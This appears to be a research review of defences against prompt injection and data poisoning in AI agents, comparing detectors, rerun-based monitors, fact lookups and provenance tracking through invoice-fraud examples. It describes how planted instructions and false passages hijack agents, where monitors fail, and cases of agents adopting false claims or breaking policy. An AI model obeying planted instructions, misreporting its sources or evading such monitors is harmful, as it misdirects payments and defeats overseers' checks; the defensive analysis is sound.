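PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, largely because its training data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The data also include 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's text didn't help when the text around it was new. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the benchmarks, but the training data contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu could audit only these two detectors, because too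 little was published about the others, and the search could find only exact copies.

Most of the detectors miss most injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless-looking task. PIGuard caught 93% of these in BIPIA, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. An attacker may gain little from such a task, but the misses show that a detector can do well on requests to send money without recognising planted instructions in general.

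Liu's study is a single-author preprint, and its tool outputs are simulated. Liu also sets each threshold on the same harmless cases used for testing, which inflates the detectors' measured performance. Attackers who adapt to a particular detector have defeated many published defences, so Liu treats all these detection rates as upper bounds.

### Comparing the content with the request

A classifier that reads only the tool output can't compare it with the user's request. One remedy is to give a general language model both. Liu tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, asking each model whether any text in the output pushes the assistant towards actions or tasks beyond the user's request. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

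At a 1% false positive rate, the two models caught 55–57% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 54–78% of those in τ-bench. The best classifiers caught more, but nobody had trained these two models for the job. On BIPIA they caught only 15% and 8%. The questions in Liu's prompt were about actions and tasks, which may be why Qwen caught just 1% of the attacks meant to change how the agent answered. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what a current large model could do.

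Rai trained a model of about 0.5 billion parameters to compare a request with a retrieved passage. The model writes a short reason, then labels the passage safe, suspicious or malicious. A larger model generated and labelled 5,233 examples, a second one relabelled them without access to the first labels, and Rai trained the small model on the examples where the two agreed. On test examples from the same generator, the small model caught 99.4% of attacks and flagged 2.6% of harmless passages. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 69.0% of the harmless passages, many of which were documentation or how-to text full of commands.

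Rai also built pairs of passages that share one sentence, such as "Delete all previous output", which is ordinary in a disk-utility manual but suspicious in the middle of a news story. The trained model labelled both passages correctly in 75% of 120 pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI v2 and 9% for Prompt Guard 1. Rai takes this as evidence that reading the user's request helps, but the text around the shared sentence also differs within each pair, so a detector could succeed without the request. When Rai blanked out the request across the main test set, the model still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless passages. The request helped a little, mostly by preventing false alarms.

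A single check took 293 to 404 milliseconds, mainly because the model writes its reason first. Rai had aimed for less than 100.

Access to the user's request doesn't help every detector. Sheltron has an input for the user's goal, but when Liu used it, detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% and false alarms on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers had not documented this use and may not have trained the model for it.

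### Rerunning the agent

A causal test examines what the agent would have done with a different context. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that an agent following a planted instruction no longer depends much on the user's request. Their method removes the request and looks for actions that remain:

1. Before the agent acts, the software makes a second context that contains the tool outputs so far. It replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools.
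2. The model produces a next step from this masked context. If it proposes a tool call, something in the tool outputs probably prompted it, and the software saves the call in a list.
3. The software turns the real agent's tool calls and the saved ones into vectors and compares them. If any pair is similar enough, it raises an alarm.

The software keeps a list because the masked run may obey a planted instruction at once, while the real agent finishes part of the user's task first. Because the software compares the calls, an injection the agent ignores doesn't stop the task.

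MELON makes an extra call to the agent's model at every step, but doesn't need access to its weights. Zhu and colleagues report that combining MELON with a defence that adds text to the prompt cut attack success on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed 68.7% of its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same combination, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time and the agent completed only 45.1% of tasks under attack. The combination also intervened in 16–29% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, so their result also needs checking. One likely source of false alarms is a user asking the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the masked run might then make the same tool calls as the original run.

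Zhang and colleagues' own system, AgentSentry, changes the content as well as the request. (Agent-Sentry, with a hyphen, is an unrelated system that uses provenance.) After each tool output, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and compares up to four versions of the next step, without executing any of the proposed calls:

| | Original content | Content with suspect text removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Run A | Run B |
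| Fixed audit question | Run C | Run D |

The audit question asks the model whether the content tries to control the agent. If so, the model quotes the controlling text and names the action it calls for. The software deletes the quoted text to produce the content for runs B and D. The main test is then:

dependence on the suspect text = share of A runs with the pending action − share of B runs with it

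With one run of each kind, the result is 1 if the action disappears when the text is removed. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the result is 1 and the action from run C also disappears in run D. It has two other rules, one for influence that grows over three tool outputs and one for actions that an earlier audit predicted.

After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned content. In 560 attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks, agents finished 92.3% of the users' tasks this way, compared with 55.4% when the system stopped at the alarm. No attack succeeded in either case. In the main evaluation, none of 949 attacks succeeded against any of three models, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 0.39% for each model. AgentSentry intervened in two to five of 97 harmless tasks.

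AgentSentry did worse in longer workflows, where the planted text took effect after a delay, passed through saved notes or was spread over several sources. There, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. It also increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 to 38 seconds and made them use 2.5 times as many tokens.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checks for injections without rerunning the agent. A separate open-weight model reads the request, the context and the agent's proposed action in one pass. The software measures attention, the weight this model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. It finds the three places in the context that receive the most attention from the action and extracts about 200 tokens around each. A second model then compares these excerpts with the request, the action and a written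 list of rules for what counts as an injection. If it finds an injection, it quotes the planted text.

AgentWatcher works with closed commercial agents because it uses attention from a different model. But attention is only indirect evidence that a piece of text caused an action, since AgentWatcher never removes the text to test whether the action changes. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. Each check takes 8.2 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues suggest running checks only before risky actions.

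### Long documents, images and tool descriptions

Many published tests use short texts. *MINE* (2026) puts the usual length at 100 to 300 words and introduces a benchmark that averages 4,032. In *LongPIBench* (2026), most detectors either flagged nearly every long input or missed the injections altogether.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured how document length affects a detector that scores short overlapping windows of text and keeps the highest score. When the threshold was low enough to catch every attack, the detector flagged 0.2% of harmless 20-word documents and 29.6% of harmless 2,000-word ones. Longer documents have more windows, so there is a greater chance that harmless text in one of them will score highly. With a threshold that allowed no false alarms, the detector still caught at least 95% of attacks at every length, so the false alarms came from lowering the threshold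 to catch the last few percent.

AgentWatcher's excerpts are meant to solve this problem. When a model summarised long government reports, attacks succeeded 86–89% of the time without a defence, 83–86% with Prompt Guard and 0–6% with AgentWatcher. However, Wang and colleagues got the same 0–6% when their second model read the whole report instead of excerpts, and the excerpts made only a small difference on their other five long-document datasets. Most of the improvement seems to come from the second model, which applies the rules.

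If an instruction appears only in an image, such as a scanned invoice, a text classifier depends on other software to extract the words, and that software may miss text that the agent's model can read. MELON could in principle catch such an attack, because it compares actions and doesn't need to find the instruction. AgentSentry would have to remove the suspect part of the image. Neither system's AgentDojo results show whether it works on images, because the benchmark's tool outputs are text.

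Tool descriptions are hard to screen for a different reason. Even a harmless description gives the model instructions, such as "call this tool before sending any payment". A detector that flags commands would therefore flag many genuine descriptions, much as Prompt Guard 1 flagged how-to text in Rai's test. The causal tests don't address this problem either. Zhu and colleagues assume that attackers can change only what tools return. Zhang and colleagues exclude malicious tool descriptions and use the same descriptions in all four of their runs.

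### The four invoice attacks

In case 1, all three kinds of check could detect the planted line in the email. A classifier trained on agent-style inputs has a good chance of flagging it, and a language-model detector can detect that the employee never requested the extra payment. In MELON's masked run, the model may make the attacker's payment even without the employee's request. In AgentSentry, the model should no longer make the payment once the software deletes the line. AgentWatcher may miss the line because one of its rules treats content from a source named in the task as harmless, and an email that appears to come from the paper supplier might qualify.

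In case 2, the invoice contains no instruction, and the payment matches the request. Deleting the account number would change the payment, but so would deleting it from a genuine invoice. A causal test can show which text an action depends on, but not whether that text is true. When Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry against attacks designed for it, the only two successful attacks presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

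In case 3, the company would have to screen tool descriptions as well as outputs. Even then, the new sentence about a clearing account would look like ordinary documentation. Comparing the description with the approved version would reveal the change, but someone would still have to decide whether it was legitimate.

In case 4, the note contains only an account number, so today's checks would find no instruction in it. Checking the original email several weeks ago might not have helped either, if the email only said that the supplier had changed banks.

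## What can detect false content that contains no instructions?

An instruction detector can't catch the altered invoice in case 2 because the invoice contains no instructions. The false account number is relevant to the task and the text around it reads normally, so a monitor has to compare the number with something outside the invoice, such as another source, a trusted record, an earlier version or a measurement.

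### Passages planted in a database

The standard test of false content uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from passages found in a database. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who can add a few passages to the database can choose the answer to a particular question. The attacker doesn't need to see the database or query the model. Each planted passage has one part that resembles the question, so that the search finds it, and another that supports the false answer.

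When an attacker planted five passages per question in a database of 2.7 million, the models gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one standard set of questions. An agent that could run its own searches gave it 52–72% of the time, depending on the question set. The planted passages almost never affected answers to other questions, and none changed in a test of 1,000 such questions. A company that spot-checked its system with unrelated questions would therefore probably not notice the attack.

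Zou and colleagues also tested several defences. Filtering out passages that a language model scores as unnatural didn't work, because a language model had written the false part, which read like ordinary text. Removing duplicates made no difference, since each passage had different wording. Rephrasing the question before the search only lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. On another question set, they retrieved 50 passages instead of five, so only about a tenth were planted, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

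These models date from 2023, but newer attacks need even less. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single document per question and presents the false answer as an update to the old one. A fraudulent notice that a supplier has changed banks is also framed as an update, so a monitor can't dismiss it just because it contradicts older records.

### Detectors that never check the facts

Rai also tested 300 PoisonedRAG passages with the small detector that compares a passage with the user's request. The detector had caught nearly all the injections in its main test, but it flagged only 0.7% of these passages. The same model had flagged 14.3% before it was tuned on injections, and a filter based on suspicious phrases flagged none. Rai's explanation is that tuning narrowed what the model flags from suspicious text in general to text that looks like an instruction. The training data included attacks labelled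 as poisoning, but those also contained instructions.

The untuned model was also a poor fact-checker. In Rai's main test, it flagged only 11.6% of attacks, along with 5.9% of harmless passages. The PoisonedRAG test had no harmless passages, so a false-positive rate can't be calculated from it. Comparing a passage with the request can't help much, because a planted passage is written to answer the request.

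In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a checking agent that looks for more than instructions. It scores each retrieved document for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within the document or with other documents, and how much its meaning differs from the others. After the model answers, a classifier checks whether the documents support the answer.

The team tested four kinds of alteration on general-knowledge questions and on a set of 40 secure-coding rules. Each run had only 15 altered cases for the questions and 12 for the rules.

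| Alteration | Caught, general knowledge | Caught, secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Added contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% | 0% |
| Swapped name or number | 0% | 58% |

In the general-knowledge test, the agent's F1 score was 96.8% for added instructions and zero for swapped names and numbers, the closest match to case 2. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The test had only 15 cases of swapped names and numbers, so the 95% confidence interval for recall on them runs up to 20%. The test also counts an altered document as missed when the search never retrieved it, so these figures may understate what the agent can catch.

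The 58% detection rate is less encouraging than it looks, because the published figures work out to seven of 12 swaps caught and 17 false alarms on 68 unaltered cases. Giri and colleagues attribute the detections to contradictions between documents, which are easier to spot when a rule contains a specific identifier or value.

The classifier that compares the answer with the documents caught no attacks when used alone. If a model accurately copies a false number from a document, its answer agrees with that document. Many tools that measure RAG quality test this agreement, so a high score doesn't show that the source is true. Giri and colleagues conclude that catching in-place edits requires knowledge from outside the retrieved text.

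### What agents do after reading false guidance

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied agents that look for security flaws in software and consult a database of 8,651 write-ups by other people. The researchers added write-ups containing a false technical claim and recorded whether the agent's plan came to depend on it.

One test used nine practice exercises in which the false write-up was the only relevant guidance. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim in all nine, and Claude did in all five it was given. The agents dismissed a real flaw in four exercises, pursued a wrong target in three, and followed corrupted logic towards the right flaw in two. The exercises were selected, so the result isn't a general success rate. In other exercises, agents rejected the false claim because source code they could see contradicted it.

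The pattern was similar for 11 real software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous flaws and accepted false claims about seven that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the claim about the remaining flaw, also a recent one, using specific knowledge of the software involved. An earlier Claude model had believed that claim.

Park and colleagues explain this by what the agent can check a claim against. Agents rejected claims that the files at hand could refute. Newer models did better on claims that only their general knowledge could refute. Every model tested adopted claims that neither could refute. The researchers sorted the real flaws into these groups partly by observed adoption, so the near-perfect fit doesn't independently confirm the explanation. The explanation is still plausible, and a supplier's account number belongs in the last group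 because neither the files nor general knowledge could refute it.

When researchers told agents to separate claims they could verify from claims they couldn't, adoption fell from 100% to about zero in all five exercises they tried. Those agents could ignore the write-up and check the source code. An accounts agent with the same instruction would mark every new account number as unverified, whether or not it was genuine, unless it had somewhere to look the number up.

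### Agreement among sources

One defence against a planted document is to require several documents to agree. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. If each of ten passages forms its own group and an attacker wrote two of them, the attacker can affect at most two of the ten answers. If the model instead reads all ten passages together, the attacker's two can affect its only answer.

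*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead maps which individual claims in different documents support or contradict each other, and keeps a consistent set with support from several sources. If it can't find one, it discards the documents and the model answers from its training. This improved factual accuracy even when all the retrieved documents contained false information. Answering from training can work for questions about history or science, but a model's training data shouldn't contain the paper supplier's bank details.

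Both methods count documents rather than independent sources. In the standard PoisonedRAG test, the search returns five passages and the attacker has planted five, so nearly everything the model reads was written by the attacker, which is why the passages agree. Park and colleagues found that retrieving several sources reduced adoption substantially when correct write-ups existed, but failed when there were none. They also warn that an attacker could publish consistent false write-ups in several places, though they didn't test this.

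For two sources, the risk is:

chance both are false = chance the first is false × chance the second is false when the first is

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of altering each of two records. If the two attacks are independent, both records will be false in one case in 10,000. If the second record is an automatic copy of the first, both will be false in one case in 100, so the second adds nothing. Most real pairs are between these extremes. Two databases run by different teams may share an administrator password, and two news sites may have used the same press release. The monitor therefore needs information about how each record came to contain the claim, which the text usually doesn't provide.

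### Looking the account up

Verify-before-act, the approach of fetching a decisive fact before an action runs, needs an authoritative record that the attacker can't change. For case 2, suppose the company keeps a supplier registry separate from the shared invoice folder. Only two employees can edit it, and they confirm every change of bank by phone. The check would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the harness holds it.
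2. Ordinary code takes the supplier's identifier from the company's own purchase order and fetches the account number in the registry.
3. The code compares this number with the one in the proposed payment. If they match, the payment goes through.
4. If they differ, an employee calls the supplier, using a phone number from the registry and not the one on the invoice.

The second step matters because evidence about one entity can't justify an action on another, even when the values match (*From Evidence to Action*, 2026). If the code took the supplier's identifier from the invoice, an attacker who was also a registered supplier could put their own identifier and account number on it. The lookup would then find the attacker's record, which is correct but for the wrong company, and confirm the payment.

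Code should also do the comparison, because an agent can misread a fact it has just fetched. In one customer-service run that Fayyazi and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked up a booking made three days earlier. It then told the customer the booking was less than 24 hours old and cancelled it with a full refund, which the airline's rules forbade.

How well the lookup works depends on the state of the registry:

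| Registry | Altered invoice | Genuine invoice, same bank | Genuine invoice, new bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and separate | Stopped | Paid | Paid |
| Out of date | Stopped | Paid | Stopped by mistake |
| Copied from the invoice folder | Paid to the attacker | Paid | Paid |

A stale registry mainly causes false alarms. It becomes more dangerous if the software corrects mismatches automatically, because the software would then send money to an account the supplier may have closed. A mismatch should therefore lead to a phone call.

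A registry copied from the invoices it is used to check is worse because nothing appears to be wrong. Suppose a nightly program fills it with bank details from the latest invoices. An altered invoice would fail the check on the day of the attack but pass the next morning, because the program would have copied the attacker's edit into the registry. An attacker could instead leave the invoice alone and persuade an employee to change the registry. The genuine invoice would then fail the check, and software that always trusted the registry would pay the attacker.

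If the registry is sound, the same lookup also covers the other three cases. It checks the number against the registry just before the payment is made, so it doesn't matter how the number got there.

### Earlier versions and direct measurements

A company without a registry may still have an earlier copy of the invoice. If the shared folder keeps old versions, a program can detect that the bank details changed after the supplier sent the file, which would be unusual for a genuine invoice. This only works if the attacker can't rewrite the version history and the first version was correct. If the attacker compromised the supplier's email account, the first version may already contain the attacker's account number. Comparing it with previous months' invoices would still reveal the new number, but the supplier may have legitimately changed banks. A signature or a record of origin can help show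 who made a change, but not whether the new content is true.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies faulty agents rather than attackers, separates exact checks from comparisons with an imperfect reference. A failed exact check always means a real error, so only comparisons cause false alarms. An account number with too few digits fails an exact check, but the attacker's account is real and passes, so the company has to rely on comparisons and accept some false alarms.

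Sometimes the monitor can check a fact directly. A security agent that reads about a safeguard in a program could check which version is installed and test whether the safeguard exists. None of the agents that Park and colleagues tested tried this. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system, ACCORD, which pauses an action that would change something and runs read-only queries to test the agent's assumptions. The paper's own system, BLACKSWAN, drafts the action, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and looks for evidence against it. This should work better than looking for supporting evidence, because an attacker will usually have supplied a lot of it.

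A measurement is only as trustworthy as the tool that makes it. If an attacker controls the server, they can probably control the version number it reports. What was measured can also change before the agent acts. For an invoice, the closest thing to a measurement is asking the bank who owns the account. Some banks offer this, but it won't help if the attacker has opened an account in a similar name.

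### Which facts are worth checking

A serious objection to checking content against authoritative records is that most of what an agent reads has no such record. Nobody keeps a registry of correct restaurant reviews or market forecasts, and even where a record exists, looking up every name, date and number in a long document would be slow and expensive.

An agent doesn't need to check everything it reads, only the facts that an important action depends on. An invoice may contain dozens of facts, but only one determines which account gets paid. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for facts stored in an agent's memory. In their example, an agent can reasonably use an old shipping address for printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They call a stored fact critical if an error in it would materially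 change the loss from the action.

A check is worth its cost only if the result could change what the agent does. Let p be the chance that the account number is false, and r the chance that the registry comparison gives the right result, for false and genuine numbers alike. Bayes' rule gives:

chance of fraud after a match = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

chance of fraud after a mismatch = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

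Suppose one number in 1,000 is false and the comparison is right 97% of the time. A match lowers the chance of fraud to about one in 32,000, while a mismatch raises it only to 3.1%, because most mismatches come from outdated entries. Suppose also that a lookup costs 10 cents, sending an invoice to an employee costs $20, and the company never recovers money sent to the wrong account.

For a $500 payment, the expected loss after a mismatch is about $16, less than the $20 an employee's time costs. The company would therefore pay even after a mismatch, so the lookup would not change its decision. The lookup becomes worthwhile at about $740. Above about $640,000, even a match leaves an expected loss of about $20 or more, so the company should send the invoice straight to an employee.

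This calculation assumes that fraud, like an accident, happens at a fixed rate. An attacker who knew the limit would frequently alter invoices for $700. The company could respond by tracking the total it has sent to each account instead of judging each payment separately.

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a program that lists the facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and chooses which to check. They tested it on 640 simulated tasks in which stored facts might have gone out of date. It approved no harmful actions, but it let only 44% of the proposed actions through. Its checks used 33.9% fewer resources than those of a fixed policy with the same information. The raw harm rate over the runs was still 7%, compared with 69% when the agent always went ahead.

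A policy of checking everything used more resources than AMV-Guard and still approved harmful actions in 24% of cases. Some facts in the test had no available check, and some checks gave wrong answers, so a policy also needs a rule for when to give up. The tests involved outdated facts and unreliable checks, not an attacker who picks the fact the program is least likely to check. An attacker might also influence which facts the program lists, since a language model helps find them. A second component uses fixed rules to add every required argument of the tool call to the list, which should include the account number for a payment.

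The reply works best for actions like payments, where the software can see which values matter. It works less well when an agent summarises research for a manager, because the manager makes the important decision later and may base it on the whole summary. It can also fail when false content persuades an agent to do nothing. AMV-Guard and BLACKSWAN intervene when an agent is about to change something, but a security agent that wrongly dismisses a real flaw may never propose a change, so nothing triggers the check. To cover that case, the company would have to treat the conclusion "no flaw found" as an action and check the information behind it before anyone relies on it.

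## What does a record of where content came from add?

To check the facts behind a payment, a company first has to know which facts the agent used and where it found them. Security researchers call this provenance. For an AI agent, it covers the source of each piece of context, who could have written it, and which later values and actions derive from it. A monitor with a provenance log can test whether a stranger's email determined where the payment went, and the attacker's wording makes little difference to that test.

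### The provenance graph

In their survey of methods for recording what agents do, Wang and colleagues model an agent's run as a graph. Each node is a piece of content or a step the agent took, and each arrow records a relation, such as one value coming from a particular document. For case 1, in which the attacker's email demands an overdue balance, the harness could build the graph like this:

1. The employee's request becomes the first node. Only an employee could have written it, so the harness labels it trusted.
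2. The agent searches the inbox for the supplier's name. An arrow runs from the request to the search, because the search term came from the request.
3. The search returns the supplier's email and the attacker's. Each gets a node that records its sender, with an arrow from the search, and the harness labels both untrusted.
4. The attacker's email contains an account number, which gets its own node and an arrow from that email.
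5. The agent calls the payment tool. An arrow labelled "recipient" runs from the account number to the call.

A monitor that follows the arrows back from the payment reaches the account number and then an email from an unknown sender. The employee's request leads to the payment only through the search.

The agent then makes the payment the employee did want. The recipient comes from the invoice that arrived with the supplier's email, which is also untrusted, so a rule against paying account numbers found in emails would stop both payments. To tell them apart, the monitor needs another fact, for example that the employee requested only one payment, or that past account numbers always came from opened invoices, not the text of an email.

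The graph also needs more detail than one node per tool call. One search returned both emails, so they would merge into a single node.

### Learning what normal graphs look like

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), which is unrelated to AgentSentry, describes a monitor that learns from past runs which graphs are normal. The monitor gets the arrows from the agent's own reports. The monitor adds instructions to the system prompt and two required fields to every tool argument. In the first field, the model lists where the value came from, which can be the user's request, earlier tool calls or both. In the second, it states whether it copied the value word for word, derived it or generated it. The monitor removes both fields before the tool runs.

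Developers also sort the tools in advance. Action tools, such as one that sends emails, have outside effects. Retrieval tools count as trusted if they read data that the company controls, such as a contact list, and as untrusted if outsiders can write what they return. Agent-Sentry examines only calls to action tools, in up to three stages:

1. A classifier looks at the graph but never interprets the text of a tool output. One version combines 100 small decision trees and uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments that come from untrusted tools and the number of sensitive arguments that don't appear in the user's request. It estimates the probability that the call is malicious, allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards. Calls in between go to the second stage.
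2. The software looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list of values from earlier harmless runs. A call passes if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. Otherwise it goes to the third stage.
3. A language model acts as judge. It reads the user's request, the proposed call, the reported sources and short excerpts of the untrusted content that supplied a value. It should allow a value that comes from ordinary description, and block one that comes from a passage giving orders or claiming authority.

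The other version of the first stage uses eleven hand-written detectors, which the software combines into rules by searching through labelled runs. One detector warns when an argument comes from a tool that never supplied it in harmless runs. In case 1, it would warn if account numbers in those runs came from opened invoices and this one came straight from an inbox search. A call that matches no rule goes through by default, which is risky in a system meant to stop unfamiliar behaviour.

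The source of a value matters as well as the value itself. In some of the office tasks, the user asks the agent to email Lily, and in others an injection does. A list of permitted recipients that includes Lily lets the attack through, and one that omits her blocks the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry detects that her address came from a tool output in the attack, and the judge then finds that the user didn't ask to email anyone.

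Sequeira and Iqbal report that Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. These figures come from rules that they fitted and tested on the same runs. They argue that this matches the information their competitors had when writing policies, but the results on unseen runs are a better guide to how the system would do in use:

| First-stage classifier and test | Injections stopped | Harmless runs allowed |
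|---|---|---|
| Rules, fitted and tested on the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules, tested on held-out runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Decision trees, tested on held-out runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Rules, fitted only on a larger generated set | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Decision trees, fitted only on the larger set | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Decision trees, held-out runs of the larger set | 96.8% | 96.4% |

The first five rows use 544 attacks and 126 harmless runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The percentages are averages over seven agents, one of which had only 11 harmless runs, so the right-hand column is rough. The larger set has 5,380 runs, and most of its requests state at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. Sequeira and Iqbal consider this more realistic than AgentDojo's requests, which leave such values for the agent to find. But the employee in the invoice example also relies on the agent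 to find the account number, which is a large part of what makes the agent useful. For such an agent, the lower figures are probably more relevant.

An attack's wording seems to have little effect on how well the system works. The system stopped between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three wordings, but none of the three was designed to make the agent misreport its sources.

How much the graph adds to detection is less clear. On the larger set, the judge alone stopped 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, about as good as the full system. However, the judge also reads the reported sources, so this result doesn't show how well it would do without provenance. With a less carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone stopped 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of harmless runs. The graph's main benefits are speed and less reliance on a judge that an attacker might manipulate. With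 the decision trees, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, which cut the average delay from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds per run. With the rules, which produced the 94.3% figure, 31% of decisions on the larger set reached the judge.

### What if the agent misreports its sources?

Agent-Sentry's graph depends on reports from the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. An injected email could falsely claim that the account number comes from the user's request, and the agent might repeat this in the source field. The agent might also name the wrong source by mistake, since there is no guarantee that a model can identify which text led it to a value.

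The software checks some of these reports. It searches the untrusted tool outputs for each argument's value, so it can catch an agent that attributes an account number to the employee when the number appears in an email. If it can't find a source, it treats the source as unknown instead of trusted. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce the dependence on the agent's reports but don't remove it.

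The search works best on exact copies. Suppose the email prints the account number in groups of four digits, the agent removes the spaces, and the source field lists the number as derived from the request. A plain text search would find no match in the email. The classifier could still use the number's absence from the request, but the number is also absent from the request in every honest payment where the agent had to look it up.

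The harness could draw the arrows itself instead of relying on the agent. It can record with certainty which tool returned which text. To link that text to later actions, it can look for copied text, which misses values the model has changed. Alternatively, it can assume that everything in the context contributed to every later action. This misses no contribution, but it makes the graph nearly useless for telling sources apart. The causal tests and attention measurements used to screen content are a third option, but they require more computation.

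### Support and permission

A context can support an action without giving permission for it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) concentrates on support because its goal is to catch agents that misunderstand an honest user. Its system, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to make three checks before an action runs. First, the model checks whether the tool suits the current step, which would catch an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. Second, it checks whether each argument follows from something in the context, which would catch an agent that requests $300 instead. Third, it works out which actions the request allows without being given the proposed one. If the request allows several actions, as "handle it" might, the agent should ask the user.

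Averaged over 11 models, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of the misaligned runs on a benchmark made up mostly of vague requests, while a model asked directly whether the action was misaligned missed 44.3%. ProvenanceGuard interrupted slightly more of the correct runs (14.5% against 10.9%), but there were only 34 of these, too few to show a real difference. On a second benchmark of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% of the misaligned runs and interrupted 13.0% of the successful ones, compared with 32.4% and 31.2% for the model asked directly.

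She and colleagues excluded attacks from their study, and their design doesn't account for them. It treats any tool output as evidence, so the attacker's email counts as support for the attacker's account number in case 1. The first check also takes the agent's own description of the current step as given. A hijacked agent would describe the step as settling an overdue balance, and the payment tool suits that description.

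*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that trusted observations authorize the type of action and its target. Trusted observations come from the user and the company running the agent, while external observations include everything the agent reads while it works. The action's other arguments can come from either group. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to transfer the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

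PROVISO uses trained components rather than applying this rule as code. It turns each piece of text into a vector and adds a learned vector for its role, so the same sentence gets a different representation when it comes from the user than when it comes from a tool. A small network, trained on the outcomes of earlier decisions, then compares the proposed action with an alternative and picks the one with the higher predicted value. This comparison lets the system account for the downside of blocking an action, too.

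On AgentDojo, PROVISO chose between the agent's own run and a recovery run after both had finished in a copy of the environment. Attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time, and agents completed 85.4% of users' tasks under attack. With the closest competing defence on task completion, which retrains the model, agents completed 83.4% of tasks and attacks succeeded 3.46% of the time. This is weak evidence for tracking provenance, because in this test the external content reached the network as part of the two runs, without its own label. Yan and colleagues also trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed against it. Companies usually can't try both versions of an action, such as a bank transfer, before choosing one.

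In the invoice task, the employee never names an account, so no trusted observation authorizes any recipient, and the rule would reject the legitimate payment as well as the attacker's. The company could solve this by treating its supplier registry as a trusted observation, which amounts to looking up the account before paying.

### From logging to enforcement

A log lets an investigator reconstruct afterwards which email led to a payment, but it doesn't stop the payment by itself. To prevent the payment, the harness has to act on the labels. The strictest way is information-flow control, which security engineers developed long before language models. The harness labels all data, works out the label of everything computed from it, and refuses actions that would break a fixed rule.

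For trust, the labels spread by this rule:

trust(result) = the lowest trust among all the inputs to the result

Suppose a payment call takes its amount from the company's purchase order, which is trusted, and its recipient from an untrusted email. The untrusted recipient makes the whole call untrusted. A company could forbid all untrusted calls, or only those with an untrusted recipient.

Secrecy follows the opposite rule, in which a result is as secret as its most secret input. A harness that prevents private data from being written to public places would have stopped the attack in the GitHub demonstration, whatever the planted issue contained.

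A language model's output depends on its whole context, so once a single untrusted email is in the context, the rule marks everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. Suppose 30% of an agent's tool outputs come from outsiders, independently of each other. Only 17% of contexts would still be trusted after five tool calls. After ten, only 3% would be, and a rule against untrusted payments would stop nearly all payments.

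CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), avoids some of this by splitting the work between two models. A planner works out the steps from the user's request, and a quarantined model processes the outside content. In case 1, the plan would contain one payment, and the line about an overdue balance couldn't add a second. The attacker could still try to get the wrong account number into the planned payment, so CaMeL also tracks where values come from and checks them before each action. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025), labels data for both trust and secrecy and enforces rules based on those labels during the run.

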